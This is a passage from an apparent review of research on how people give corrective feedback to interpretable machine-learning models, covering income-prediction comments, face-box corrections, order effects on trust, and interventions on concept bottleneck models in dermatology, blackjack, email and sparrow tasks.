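The income study suggests that this is a real danger. Compared with seeing the prediction alone, also seeing the chart made participants who had done well in practice more accurate at judging incomes, but made those who had done badly less accurate. The weaker participants more often agreed with the model when it was wrong. This finding is tentative because each group had only 12 people. Showing the chart had no detectable effect on the model, whose accuracy improved by 12 to 14 percentage points in all three groups during the early stage. But Ghai and colleagues trained the model only on the participants' income judgements, so they didn't test whether training it on the written comments would have helped.

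### More or less, but by how much?

Most comments about weights gave a direction without a number. One participant wrote that marital status "should be weighted somewhat less". Some participants returned to the same feature in question after question, which suggested to the researchers that these participants had a desired range in mind.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni cite this study as evidence that lay people are not good at adjusting weights. That claim goes further than the study, in which participants wrote comments and did not set any weights that could be scored. Ghai and colleagues say only that lay people may find it challenging to make accurate numerical corrections.

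There is good reason to expect people to find this difficult. The income model was a logistic regression, which adds up the weights of a person's features to get the log odds of a high income. If being married has a weight of 1.2, it multiplies the odds of a high income by e^1.2, or about 3.3. Someone who says marriage should count "somewhat less" could mean a weight of 1.0, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7, or a weight of 0.5, which multiplies them by about 1.6.

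The best weight for a feature also depends on the rest of the model. Married people tend to be older, and older people tend to earn more. If the model has no information about age, part of the effect of age will show up in the weight for marriage. Adding age would lower the best weight for marriage, though nothing about marriage has changed. So someone could know a great deal about marriage and income and still not know the best weight. In a neural network, there may be no single weight that corresponds to a bar in the chart.

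The main problem with asking people for magnitudes is that they don't know the right weights, and a more precise slider won't fix that. A slider that immediately shows how predictions change might still help, because people can judge the results without knowing the right weight in advance. In *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (2022), end users changed the weights of a model's attributes. Overall, their changes made the model fairer by a standard measure of how differently it treated groups, but some people's changes made it less fair.

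Another solution is to ask people only for the direction of a correction, not its size. Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *No Explainability without Accountability*, had people read 20 emails about hockey or baseball and name the three words in each that best showed which sport it was about. The researchers then raised each word's weight by 20% for the sport that the person had named and lowered it by 20% for the other. Although the 20% was arbitrary, these changes raised the accuracy of a weak classifier from 76.5% to 86.2% on average.

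*Knowledge Elicitation via Sequential Probabilistic Inference for High-Dimensional Prediction* (2016) reports that a linear model's predictions improved even when the only feedback was whether features were relevant. The number of answers needed for a given improvement was of the same order as the number of extra training examples.

### Naming a reason that isn't shown

In the income study, only one participant suggested adding a feature that was not in the chart ("should take age into account"). Ghai and colleagues conclude that people are more inclined to criticise features they see than to recall ones they don't. But the Enron students, who could see the whole email, readily suggested new words. So did the people who read the sports emails. When the classifier was weak, 77% of the words they named were not among its three most important words.

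This difficulty therefore comes largely from the interface. People would probably make more additions if they saw the whole record and were asked "what is missing?" than if they saw a chart of five bars. Seeing the classifier's choices may also influence their answers. When people saw its top three words, 28% of the words they named were among those three, compared with 21% when they didn't see them. With a more accurate classifier, the figures were 52% and 40%.

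Smith-Renner and colleagues also had some participants name words without seeing any explanation, a comparison the newsgroup experiment lacked. After the researchers applied the feedback, the classifiers' accuracy differed by less than 0.2 percentage points between people who had seen explanations and people who had not, so explanations did not noticeably improve the feedback for this task.

That result probably applies better to adding reasons than to removing them. Anyone who knows hockey can suggest "goalie" without knowing what the classifier uses, but nobody would think to remove "Posting" unless they saw that the classifier relied on it.

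People can also know a good reason that the model cannot use. One of the Enron students wanted to file a message under Enron News because it came from the company's chairman, but the classifier had no information about job titles. A better interface could record this suggestion, but a developer would have to add the data. Reasons that apply to only one case can also be hard to use. *Talking Back* (2025) proposes letting people mark which columns in a table made a particular row a good or bad match. If the chosen columns matter for every row, software can train on just those columns. If they matter only for that row, using them may require more radical changes to the learning algorithm.

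### Willingness and frustration

The students in the Enron study commented generously, but they were sitting with a researcher who had asked for their help. In the income study, where participants worked online and comments were optional, only about 30% of trials produced a usable comment. Participants who said they didn't enjoy effortful thinking were less satisfied when they had to deal with explanations.

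Smith-Renner and colleagues tested how explanations and feedback affect people's willingness to use a classifier. They ran the sports experiment twice, with 180 people each time. The first classifier had learned from 16 emails and was 76.5% accurate, and the second had learned from 200 and was 94.4% accurate. Half the participants saw the three words that had most influenced each prediction. Within each half, a third gave no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected the predicted sport, and a third named three useful words.

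Participants imagined using the classifier to sort their boss's email. With the weaker classifier, the share who agreed that this would frustrate them was:

| | No feedback | Confirm or correct the label | Name three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 27% | 23% |
| Explanation | 73% | 62% | 48% |

Explanations increased frustration and feedback reduced it. Explanations raised frustration about as much among people who could give feedback as among those who couldn't, which doesn't fit the researchers' suspicion that people would be frustrated by seeing faults they couldn't fix. In their written answers, people mostly blamed the classifier's poor quality. With the better classifier, neither explanations nor feedback had a significant effect on frustration. But among people who saw no explanation, those who had to name words trusted this classifier less than those who gave no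 feedback. The effect of feedback on trust may depend on the task. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) found in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* that trust fell when people adjusted boxes on images but not when they edited lists of words.

Almost everyone thought being able to give feedback was important, and some thought labels were not enough. In the second experiment, 17 of the 60 people who could only confirm or correct labels called their feedback inadequate, and several wanted to say why the classifier was wrong. One wrote that "simply telling it that it was wrong may make it less accurate".

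The people giving feedback underestimated how much labels can help. In the first experiment, adding each person's 20 labels to the training data raised accuracy by 7.1 percentage points, while the words they named raised it by 9.7. The classifier started with only 16 examples, so 20 more made a large difference. In the second experiment, labels added 0.7 points and words added 1.4. Words did somewhat better both times, but neither kind of feedback could improve the classifier much once it was good.

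Participants also expected their feedback to improve the classifier. In the first experiment, 82% of those who gave feedback thought the classifier would now correctly label an email it had got wrong. So did 53% of those who gave no feedback, although nothing had happened that could have improved it. Some participants believed that such programs learn from their own mistakes or get better with use. People who believe this may see little need to correct a model, so an interface should tell them whether the model learns from their answers and when it will next change.

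## How accurately people correct highlighted image regions

People can express less by moving a box than by writing a comment, but researchers can measure exactly how good the new position is. Pesenti and colleagues measured corrections this way in two experiments with 713 people. They wanted to settle a dispute about whether the order in which people see a model's mistakes affects how well they correct it.

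In explanatory interactive learning, the software sets what people review and in what order. People who see many bad explanations early might become suspicious and change good ones, while people who see good explanations first might stop checking. Psychologists call this an order effect. If it is strong, a correction depends partly on the item's place in the queue, not only on what the person knows.

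### Two studies that disagreed

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, showed 153 people photographs with boxes that the researchers had placed by hand but presented as a face detector's output. Each participant reviewed three rounds of 30 photographs and saw 18 mistakes in total, either a box around something that wasn't a face or a face without a box. The detector's simulated accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds for one group, fell from 90% to 70% for another, and stayed at 80% for a third.

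About half of the participants deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones, and the researchers told them that the detector would learn from these corrections between rounds. The others only judged whether each result was right. People noticed when the detector got better or worse, but this had no detectable effect on how much they trusted it at the end. Those who had corrected the detector thought it was less accurate and trusted it less than those who had only judged its results, although both groups had seen the same boxes. The difference between the groups accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust.

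Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI*, did find an order effect, in a very different task. They analysed the results of 110 students who used a search tool to check whether the cooks in 30 videos followed nine kitchen rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. A neural network found the videos that matched each search. It recognised some things well, such as carrots, and others badly, such as pineapples. Four rules involved things it recognised well, four involved things it recognised badly, and the ninth checked that students were paying attention. Some students started with the network's strengths and the others with its weaknesses.

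Students who saw the network's strengths first gave more wrong answers about the rules, which the researchers attribute to students relying too heavily on the network. Students who saw its weaknesses first made fewer mistakes but underestimated how well the network recognised the things it was good at. Some students also saw explanations of why a video had matched, but these did not remove the effect. The explanations made students more confident that they could predict the network's results, but their predictions were right about 60% of the time with or without explanations, compared with 50% for guessing.

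Neither study tested whether order affects the quality of corrections. Honeycutt and colleagues measured only what people thought of the detector. The students in the cooking study chose which videos to watch and couldn't correct the network.

### Does correcting a model make people trust it less?

The 2020 experiment also left it unclear why trust fell, because only the people who corrected boxes believed that the detector was learning from them. In their 2026 paper, Honeycutt and colleagues separated the effect of correcting boxes from the effect of this belief. They kept the data from two of the original groups and recruited two new ones, for a total of 107 people, all of whom saw a detector with a constant accuracy of 80%.

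Believing that the detector was learning made no significant difference. People who corrected boxes had a more negative view of how the detector had changed over the three rounds. But they did not trust it significantly less, and the difference in perceived accuracy was just short of significant. Honeycutt and colleagues still conclude that correcting boxes lowers trust, but the evidence for this comes mainly from the 2020 experiment.

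They also ran two experiments, with 144 and 94 people, on a classifier that sorted passages from textbooks into history and computer science. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the predicted subject, and some also changed the list of five words that had most influenced the prediction. Trust did not differ significantly between these groups. The classifier's accuracy stayed the same over the three rounds, as the face detector's had, but participants in every group thought the classifier improved, whereas participants in the face experiment had thought the detector got worse.

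Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how objective the task is. A box that misses a face is plainly wrong, and fixing it may make the mistake more memorable. Choosing the five best words is partly subjective, so it may feel more like teaching the classifier one's own way of thinking. The experiments can't confirm this because the tasks also differed in other ways. The word lists explained a prediction, while a box around a face, they write, is "less of an explanation than it is part of the classification".

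Lower trust doesn't necessarily make corrections worse. A suspicious person may check each box more carefully, or start moving boxes that were right. Trust matters more if the same people have to rely on the model afterwards. Honeycutt and colleagues mention train operators who distrusted automatic alarms and disabled them, and accidents then increased.

### Six seconds to correct a box

Pesenti and colleagues measured the corrections themselves. Their participants had six seconds to confirm or move the box in each blurred photograph. As in the 2020 study, the face detector did not exist. The researchers blurred the photographs heavily because they thought order might have little influence if every mistake was obvious. For the first experiment, they tested a larger set of photographs on 19 people and chose the easy and difficult ones from those where these people had placed the box best and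 worst.

In the first experiment, 359 people reviewed the same 40 photographs. For one group, the share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half of the session to 80% in the second. For another group it fell from 80% to 40%, and for a third it stayed at 60%. The researchers scored each answer by how much of the face it covered.

Average coverage was 0.75 or 0.76 in all three groups. It was 0.88 on easy photographs and 0.62 on difficult ones. It was also higher when the model's box had been correct (0.80) than when it had been misplaced (0.69).

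The order of the mistakes made little difference. The clearest effect was on misplaced boxes in difficult photographs, where agreement with the model averaged 0.19 in the group that saw most of the mistakes early and 0.24 in each of the other groups. Early mistakes seem to have made people slightly less willing to accept a doubtful box. How much better people did on correct boxes than on misplaced ones also varied slightly between groups, but Pesenti and colleagues say this may be noise. The groups rated the model's accuracy and trustworthiness almost identically, at 3.06, 3.11 and 3.13 on a scale from 1 to 7.

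The second experiment tested whether impressions carry over from one session to the next. Its 354 participants each reviewed two sets of 40 photographs. In the first session, 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes were correct, depending on the group. The participants then waited five seconds while the model supposedly learned from everyone's feedback. In the second session, 60% of the boxes were correct for every group.

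People responded to the quality of the boxes in the first session, when average agreement with the model was 0.42, 0.57 and 0.70 in the three groups. In the second session, average agreement was between 0.61 and 0.63 in every group, and average coverage was 0.78 in all three. People who had seen the model improve did slightly worse on misplaced boxes (0.68, compared with 0.69 and 0.70) and rated the model no differently from the other groups. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear that a model has changed.

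### Were the corrections better than none?

Pesenti and colleagues describe the quality of the feedback as generally satisfactory, but they do not compare it with the score a participant would get by confirming every box, which was 0.65 in the first experiment. In their published counts, the easy and difficult photographs had the same mix of boxes that fitted the face, overlapped it by a quarter or missed it, so this baseline applies to both.

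In this table, the middle column is a calculation from those counts, not a result that the researchers report:

| Boxes in the first experiment | Participants | Confirming everything | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All boxes | 0.76 | 0.65 | +0.11 |
| Easy photographs | 0.88 | 0.65 | +0.23 |
| Difficult photographs | 0.62 | 0.65 | −0.03 |
| Misplaced boxes | 0.69 | 0.125 | +0.565 |
| Correct boxes | 0.80 | 1.00 | −0.20 |
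| Correct boxes in difficult photographs | 0.67 | 1.00 | −0.33 |

Participants improved the misplaced boxes a great deal, but they also made some correct boxes worse. Misplaced boxes made up 40% of the total, so improving them raised the average by 0.4 × 0.565, or about 0.23. Changes to the correct boxes lowered it by 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12, about half of that gain. On difficult photographs, the losses slightly exceeded the gains.

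The second session of the second experiment had a similar result. Four boxes that had missed the face now overlapped it by a quarter, so a participant who confirmed every box would have scored 0.675. Participants averaged 0.78 overall and 0.66 on difficult photographs.

In the first experiment, participants erred more by changing correct boxes than by deferring too much to the model. Someone who corrected every box perfectly would have an average agreement with the model of 0.65, because they would leave the correct boxes alone and move the rest. Participants averaged only about 0.55. They kept slightly too much of the misplaced boxes (0.18, compared with 0.125 for a perfect corrector) but moved away from the correct boxes much more than they should have.

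The value of the corrections therefore depends on how good the model already is. Suppose a share q of the boxes is correct, and people go on scoring 0.80 on correct boxes and 0.69 on misplaced ones. Their average is then

0.80q + 0.69(1 − q)

while confirming everything scores

q + 0.125(1 − q)

The two are equal when q is about 0.74, so these participants would on average make the boxes worse if more than about three-quarters of them were already correct. On difficult photographs, the reported averages imply a score of about 0.55 on misplaced boxes, and the break-even point falls to about 56%. This could be a problem for explanatory interactive learning, because the software often requests corrections on the items where the model's predictions are least certain. If people also find those items hard to judge, their corrections will be least likely to help there.

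Lower coverage doesn't always mean a harmful correction. Moving a correct box by a tenth of its width and height leaves a coverage of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. An average of 0.80 could therefore mean that people nudged every correct box, or that they left four-fifths of them alone and moved the rest off the face. Nudges would probably do little harm in training, but moving a box off the face could teach a network to use the background. Pesenti and colleagues report average coverage rather than the share of correct boxes that people moved, so it is hard to tell which happened more. The instruction to move any box that could be even slightly better placed may have encouraged nudging.

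People also lose some coverage through imprecise clicking. In the trial run with 19 people, average coverage for misplaced boxes was about 0.84 even in easy photographs, where people presumably knew where the face was.

The result for difficult photographs also needs some caution. The researchers had chosen these photographs because people did badly on them, so a low score was expected, and with only 20 photographs, a different selection could easily turn −0.03 into a small gain. But the damage to correct boxes was too large to explain this way, and it also occurred on easy photographs, where coverage of the correct boxes averaged 0.92.

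The averages leave out the 6% to 8% of trials in which people gave no answer or made their last move in the final twentieth of a second. The researchers got the same results when they included the last-moment answers. A real system would probably leave a box where it was if nobody responded. Counting all the excluded trials as confirmed boxes would lower the overall average in the first experiment only from 0.76 to about 0.75.

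An interface could prevent some of the damage by offering a "can't tell" button or by ignoring very small moves. Developers could also ask several people about the same photograph and change the box only if most of them move it in the same direction.

### Where order might still matter

Pesenti and colleagues conclude that order effects are not a significant obstacle to explanatory interactive learning. The evidence is good for the task they studied. Each group had about 120 people, and the planned sample gave an 82% chance of detecting a small-to-medium effect. A large effect would almost certainly have shown up. Even the clearest difference was only 0.05, much smaller than the gap between easy and difficult photographs. That difference might also have a cause other than order effects, because everyone in a group saw the photographs in the same fixed sequence.

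It is less clear that the conclusion applies to other tasks. Anyone can check a box around a face by looking at the photograph, so trusting the detector saves almost no work. In the cooking study, trusting the network meant watching fewer videos. First impressions may matter more when checking takes more effort, which would explain why the two studies disagree. A radiologist who has to study each X-ray closely to judge a heat map is arguably more like the students in the cooking study than the people checking faces. As far as these studies show, no experiment has yet varied the effort that checking takes while people correct explanations.

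An average can also hide effects that differ between people. In *User Profiling in Human-AI Design*, Nourani, Hashky and Ragan repeated the cooking task and grouped the 376 people whose results they analysed by personality and by their existing knowledge of and attitudes towards AI. They report that first impressions may affect these groups differently. If early mistakes made some people more suspicious and others less suspicious, the average could stay the same even though individuals' corrections changed.

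They also describe an earlier study in which first impressions affected the trust of people who knew the subject but not that of novices. This would be a reason to worry about experts. But almost everyone is experienced at recognising faces, and order did not affect trust in the face experiments, so the two findings don't fully agree.

Developers can guard against order effects within a session without waiting for a final answer. The software can still select the most useful items and then shuffle them for each person. Effects that carry over between sessions would be harder to avoid because, as Pesenti and colleagues note, this would require new people for each session.

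### Finding a face and judging a reason

The face experiments show that people can spot and correct a misplaced region when they know what belongs there and can see it. They provide much less evidence about whether people can judge a model's reasons. Pesenti and colleagues treat the box as an explanation of why a classifier decided that a photograph contains a face. But they told participants that the model had learned to locate faces and asked them to evaluate its accuracy, so participants were judging the box as the model's answer.

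These two questions can have different right answers. Suppose a classifier detects a face in a blurred photograph partly from the shoulders below it. A box around the shoulders would be a wrong answer to "where is the face?", but the shoulders may be good evidence that a face is there, and people may well use them too when the face is blurred. Someone who moved the box up to the face would be scored as correct in the experiment, but might be teaching a real classifier to ignore useful evidence.

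The experiments also couldn't test whether people can discover the hidden reasons for a model's predictions, because no model was involved. The researchers positioned each misplaced face box separately, so the errors had no shared cause for participants to find. A network that relies on hospital tags will repeat the same kind of mistake, and a radiologist might recognise the pattern only after seeing several X-rays. This repetition could make a real bug easier to notice than a single misplaced box, unless the highlighted region looks like a plausible reason for the prediction.

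The task also required no specialist knowledge. Everyone knows what a face is, so low scores on difficult photographs probably reflect what people could see through the blur in six seconds rather than what they knew. A doctor may see a highlighted shadow on an X-ray clearly and still not know whether it is evidence of pneumonia. More time would help people see through the blur, but it might not help the doctor interpret the shadow.

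The experiments' design prevented some mistakes that matter in practice. Every photograph contained a face, so participants never had to decide that nothing in an image supported the prediction. The boxes also had a fixed size, so the experiments can't measure how often people would mark too much, which was the most harmful error in Ghitu and colleagues' tests.

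## How people correct the concepts a model detects

Moving a box can tell a model where the evidence is, but not what it is. A concept bottleneck model allows a more specific objection, because it names the properties it has detected. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, define it as a model that predicts in two stages:

y = f(g(x))

Here x is the input, such as a photograph of a bird. The first stage, g, estimates whether each concept on a fixed list is present. The second, f, predicts the label y from those estimates alone, so the concepts form a bottleneck. Training such a model requires examples annotated with the concepts as well as the label.

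An intervention replaces some of the values in g(x) with a person's own values, and f then recomputes the label. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, illustrate this with a bird whose striped chest the model has missed. In their system a concept's value runs from −1 (absent) to 1 (present), and f is a weighted sum that the logistic function turns into a probability. Suppose there are only three concepts, with invented weights, and a positive score means a Savannah sparrow while a negative one means a Le Conte's sparrow:

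| | Weight | Model's value | After the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped chest | 2 | −0.5 | 1 |
| White throat | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Warm-coloured chest | −2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Score | | −0.2 | 2.8 |
| Probability of Savannah sparrow | | 45% | 94% |

One click on "striped chest" changes the model's prediction from Le Conte's sparrow to Savannah sparrow. The person only needs to know what stripes look like and doesn't have to know either species.

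### Correcting a prediction without correcting the model

An intervention by itself changes only one prediction. It does not change f or g, so if the model misses the stripes on the next sparrow, someone has to correct that concept again. Gradient penalties and altered copies of training items do change how a network treats new items.

Developers can make the change last by saving people's interventions as new concept labels and retraining g, but this also makes mistakes last. Wrongly clicking "striped chest" spoils one prediction, which the person can still ignore, but if the click becomes a training label, it can affect predictions for birds that person never saw. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that wrong concept labels corrupt the bottleneck, on which both the predictions and the explanations depend.

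### True values, inserted automatically

Koh and colleagues tested interventions on two models, one for knee X-rays and one for bird photographs. The X-ray model predicted the severity of arthritis from ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. When it received the true values of two concepts, its typical error fell from more than 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. The bird model identified 200 species from 112 concepts. Its accuracy also rose substantially, but only after interventions on several groups of concepts.

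In both tests, a program rather than a person made the corrections. It inserted the recorded value of each concept, in a fixed order for the X-rays and a random order for the birds, without first having to identify which concepts were wrong. The X-ray values did come from radiologists, mostly from a single reader for each image, so the result suggests what a radiologist could contribute if asked about every concept in turn. For the birds, the researchers had replaced individual annotations with a majority vote for the species, so if most crows in the data were recorded as having black wings, all of them were. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic for this reason, and because the test assumes that experts make no mistakes. They write that showing a real benefit for radiologists would require more careful human studies.

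Researchers still use the same procedure. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) simulates interventions by inserting the true concepts. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) replaces only the wrong concepts in cancer images and acknowledges that this assumes someone already knows which ones are wrong. In *NeRD* (2026), a program corrected skin-disease concepts only in cases with a wrong diagnosis and at least one wrong concept. Accuracy rose from 80.8% to 85.8%, with 2.26 corrections per case. Clinicians would have to find those cases themselves, which would be a large part of the work.

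The bottleneck can be useful even when nobody intervenes. Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto new backgrounds so that each species had its own kind of scenery in training and a different kind in testing. An ordinary network misclassified 63% of the test birds, while the bottleneck models misclassified 48% to 50%. Several species share each concept, so a concept such as "black wing" is less closely tied to one background than a species is. This protection depends on the choice of concepts, and it was far from complete, since the bottleneck models still misclassified about half the birds.

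### Dermatologists and blackjack players

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had real people make the interventions. In one study, 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a benign growth. The model detected 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". It correctly diagnosed 88.5% of its test images but only 70% of those in the study. Every participant could move a slider for each concept and see whether the model's diagnosis changed, and half also saw heat maps.

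In the other study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played 15 games of blackjack, 14 of them with a model that recommended moves. The model's concepts described the cards, for example the total of the player's hand. One version of the model recommended the best move 98.9% of the time and the other 81.3%. The researchers divided the participants into eight groups of 13, and four groups could change the concepts.

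Many people left the sliders alone. Seven of the 12 dermatology participants moved them, as did 23 of the 52 blackjack players who could. Furby and colleagues counted an intervention as correcting an error if the person changed the concept only once and set it close to 0 or 1. They counted all other interventions, including repeated changes and intermediate values, as exploring how the model responds.

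| | Dermatology | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 93 | 243 |
| Correcting an error | 48 | 83 |
| Exploring | 45 | 160 |
| Changed the model's prediction | 14 | 29 |

This rule gives only a guess at what people meant. A doctor who is fairly sure that a lesion is scaly might stop the slider at 0.8 and be counted as exploring, while someone who flips a concept once out of curiosity would be counted as correcting. Still, the blackjack results fit the labels fairly well. Players with the less accurate model made nearly two-thirds of the interventions, and they corrected errors more often than players with the accurate one. Players intervened less as the session went on, except when the model had detected a concept wrongly, when they continued to make about two interventions per hand.

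People's changes often made the concepts more accurate, both in the dermatology study and with the less accurate blackjack model. With the accurate blackjack model there was little to correct, and people's exploring at first made the concepts worse. But the models' predictions mostly didn't improve along with the concepts. In the dermatology study, they were about as accurate after one to three interventions as before, or slightly less so. Only the less accurate blackjack model's predictions kept up or improved.

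Furby and colleagues conclude that people and models rely on different concepts. If f gives "scale" a weight close to zero, a doctor can correct that concept without changing the diagnosis. Only about one intervention in seven changed the diagnosis, but there were so few interventions, about half of them exploratory, that it is hard to tell how much of this is due to the weights. Someone exploring may also leave the sliders in positions that don't reflect their opinion.

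The dermatology participants' own decisions changed little. Those who intervened were right 78.6% of the time, and those who did not were right 78.0% of the time. Blackjack players benefited from seeing the concepts. With the accurate model, players who saw the concepts chose the best move 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% for players who saw only the recommendation. With the other model, players who saw the concepts chose it 81.4% of the time, compared with 78.1%. Being able to change the concepts brought no significant further gain, though with only 13 players per group, the study could have missed a moderate one.

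Furby and colleagues also suggest that interventions helped doctors trust the model to the right degree. Where doctors changed nothing, they agreed with the model on 82% of images, which is too often for a model with 70% accuracy. Where they intervened, they agreed with its original diagnosis 66% of the time. But it is at least as plausible that doctors moved the sliders because they already disagreed with the diagnosis.

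### Emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues ran much larger experiments and replaced the sliders with on-off boxes, because a concept such as a white throat is either present or absent. In one experiment, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people classified sparrows as Le Conte's or Savannah after seeing three example photographs of each. Everyone judged ten items, chosen so that the model was right on exactly eight. Some people had no help, some saw the model's label, some also saw which of six concepts it had detected, and some could change those concepts and watch the label update.

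| Support | Emails classified correctly | Sparrows classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

For emails, all three kinds of support were significantly better than none, but they didn't differ significantly from each other. For sparrows, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people without help, and neither was significantly better than the group with labels alone. Being able to change the concepts raised accuracy by at most a percentage point over just seeing them. The best groups did only slightly better than the 80% the model would have scored alone.

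Seeing concepts helped people resist some of the model's errors. On emails that the model misclassified, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. People may find it easier to reject a wrong label when the concepts shown with it don't fit the email.

About a third of the people who could change concepts never did (31 of 87 with emails and 30 of 86 with sparrows). The rest changed concepts more often when the model had detected them wrongly. With emails, people changed 22% of the wrongly detected concepts and 9% of the correctly detected ones. With sparrows, they changed 33% and 5%.

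With sparrows, people were right on 88% of the items where they intervened and 79% of those where they did not. With emails, the difference was not significant (82% and 83%). Excluding people who never intervened raised the interactive sparrow group's accuracy to 86%, significantly higher than the label-only group's 79%.

This comparison has a self-selection problem. People who click on concepts may be more careful than those who don't, and the label-only group still contained its less careful members. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it explains the whole result, because leaving out the same kind of people in the email experiment produced no comparable gain. This is somewhat reassuring, but care may matter more with unfamiliar birds than with familiar emails. The result is also only just significant (p = 0.049). Comparing the whole groups avoids the self-selection problem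 and shows no significant benefit from being able to intervene.

Bogani and colleagues attribute the difference between the experiments to the tasks. People already felt confident about emails, and concepts such as "operational tone" are more subjective than a striped chest. A simpler reason may be that corrections could barely improve the email model. In the paper's supplement, the model classified 92.3% of 1,000 test emails correctly when it used its own detections and 93% when it was given the true value of every concept. The same change raised the sparrow model's accuracy from 81.4% to 100%. The 100% comes partly from the dataset, which gives every bird of a species the same concept labels, but the contrast is still large.

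The researchers also excluded 38% of participants from the sparrow experiment, mostly for failing attention checks and disproportionately from the group without help. They then assigned people directly instead of at random to fill the groups, though the results were the same for the first 400 people, who were assigned at random. If those who remained in the unaided group were unusually attentive, the benefit of help may be larger than it appears.

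### Did people change the right concepts?

The published intervention rates are enough to estimate how well people told wrong concepts from right ones, counting changed wrong concepts as hits and changed right ones as false alarms. The last three rows of this table are calculations from those rates, and Bogani and colleagues do not report them:

| | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong concepts changed | 22% | 33% |
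| Right concepts changed | 9% | 5% |
| Sensitivity (d′, where 0 means unable to tell them apart) | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Criterion (c, where a positive value means reluctance) | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Share of interventions that hit a wrong concept, if 10% are wrong | 21% | 42% |

People were about twice as sensitive to errors about sparrows as to errors about emails, but equally reluctant to make corrections in both tasks. Measured sensitivity may have been lower for emails partly because the reference labels were less reliable. When two of the researchers independently decided which concepts were present in the selected emails, they agreed on only 74% of the concepts, compared with 90% for the sparrows.

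These values pool everyone's answers, including those of people who never clicked. If those people saw the same mix of right and wrong concepts as everyone else, leaving them out would raise d′ to roughly 0.7 for emails and 1.4 for sparrows. Under the same assumption, the people who did click would have changed about half of the wrong sparrow concepts.

The last row shows why most changes can be wrong even when the false-alarm rate is low. If 100 of 1,000 sparrow concepts were wrong, people would, at the observed rates, change 33 of the wrong ones and 45 (5%) of the 900 right ones. Only 42% of their changes would be to wrong concepts. If all the changes stayed in place, the number of wrong concepts would rise from 100 to 112. The changes would reduce the number of wrong concepts only if more than about 13% of sparrow concepts, or 29% of email concepts, were wrong. The participants who moved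 boxes around faces had a similar break-even point.

The 10% assumption matters a great deal. The sparrow model made up to two errors among the six concepts for each bird. With one error per bird, 57% of the interventions would be on a concept the model got wrong.

Many of the apparent false alarms may not have been mistakes. The instructions told participants that they could change concepts to see whether the classification would change. Someone who switches off "white throat" for this reason isn't denying that the throat is white, and may switch it back on afterwards. The instructions also asked participants to adjust the concepts to match their own assessment, so a click could be either an experiment or a correction. The five people with the best classifications won £5 each, but nobody was paid for correcting concepts.

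This ambiguity does little harm in a single decision, because the person knows why they clicked. It becomes a serious problem if developers retrain the model on the clicks. At the sparrow rates and with 10% of concepts wrong, more than half of the new labels would be false. An interface could avoid this by giving people separate controls for trying out a change and for reporting an error, and by saving only the reports.

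Concept errors may also lead people to reject correct predictions. Bogani and colleagues explored this in the sparrow data, using only birds that the model had classified correctly. People who couldn't change the concepts seemed less likely to accept the correct label with each additional concept error, while people who could change them showed no such tendency. The difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.042), but the decline in the first group was not significant by itself. Perhaps people have less reason to reject a label if they can correct a wrong concept and see that the label stays the same.

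### Right corrections that make predictions worse

Correcting a concept value can make a model less accurate. Koh and colleagues trained one X-ray model to put much more weight on predicting the severity of arthritis than on detecting concepts such as "bone spur". Its values for these concepts no longer matched their meaning, and replacing them with the true values slightly increased its error.

In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) studied such failures with drawings of fictional robots called Glorps and Drents. They wrote the rule that separates the two, so they knew which concepts mattered. With the right concepts, inserting one true concept value per robot raised a concept bottleneck model's accuracy from 84.5% to 91.8%. But when software had labelled the training concepts, inserting every true value lowered accuracy from 72% to 54%.

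The cause was leakage, where a concept's value carries information beyond whether the concept is present. A value of 0.6 for "square head" might be typical of Glorps and 0.8 typical of Drents, even though both count as "present". If f has learned to use this difference, replacing either value with 1 removes that information. Skirzyński and colleagues confirmed this by rounding the models' own concept values to 0 or 1. No concept changed from present to absent or the reverse, yet accuracy fell about as much as it had with the true values.

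People also can't correct a concept that isn't on the list. In one version of the robot task, the list covered only six of the ten foot shapes that appeared in testing. Someone could recognize an unlisted shape, such as a pointed foot, but would have no way to mark it. With every listed concept corrected, the model correctly classified 92% of the robots with listed foot shapes but only 77% of the others.

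### People who aren't sure

Participants in Bogani and colleagues' experiments could answer only yes or no, but a photograph may not show the feature clearly, as when a bird's tail is behind a branch. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) asked 89 people recruited online to describe two bird photographs each. For each of 28 features, such as wing colour or beak shape, participants picked the options they found plausible and dragged bars to show how likely each one was. Someone might give a beak a 70% chance of being dagger-shaped and a 30% chance of being pointed. The researchers later inserted the 4,984 answers into models, but the participants never saw a model, so they were not correcting one.

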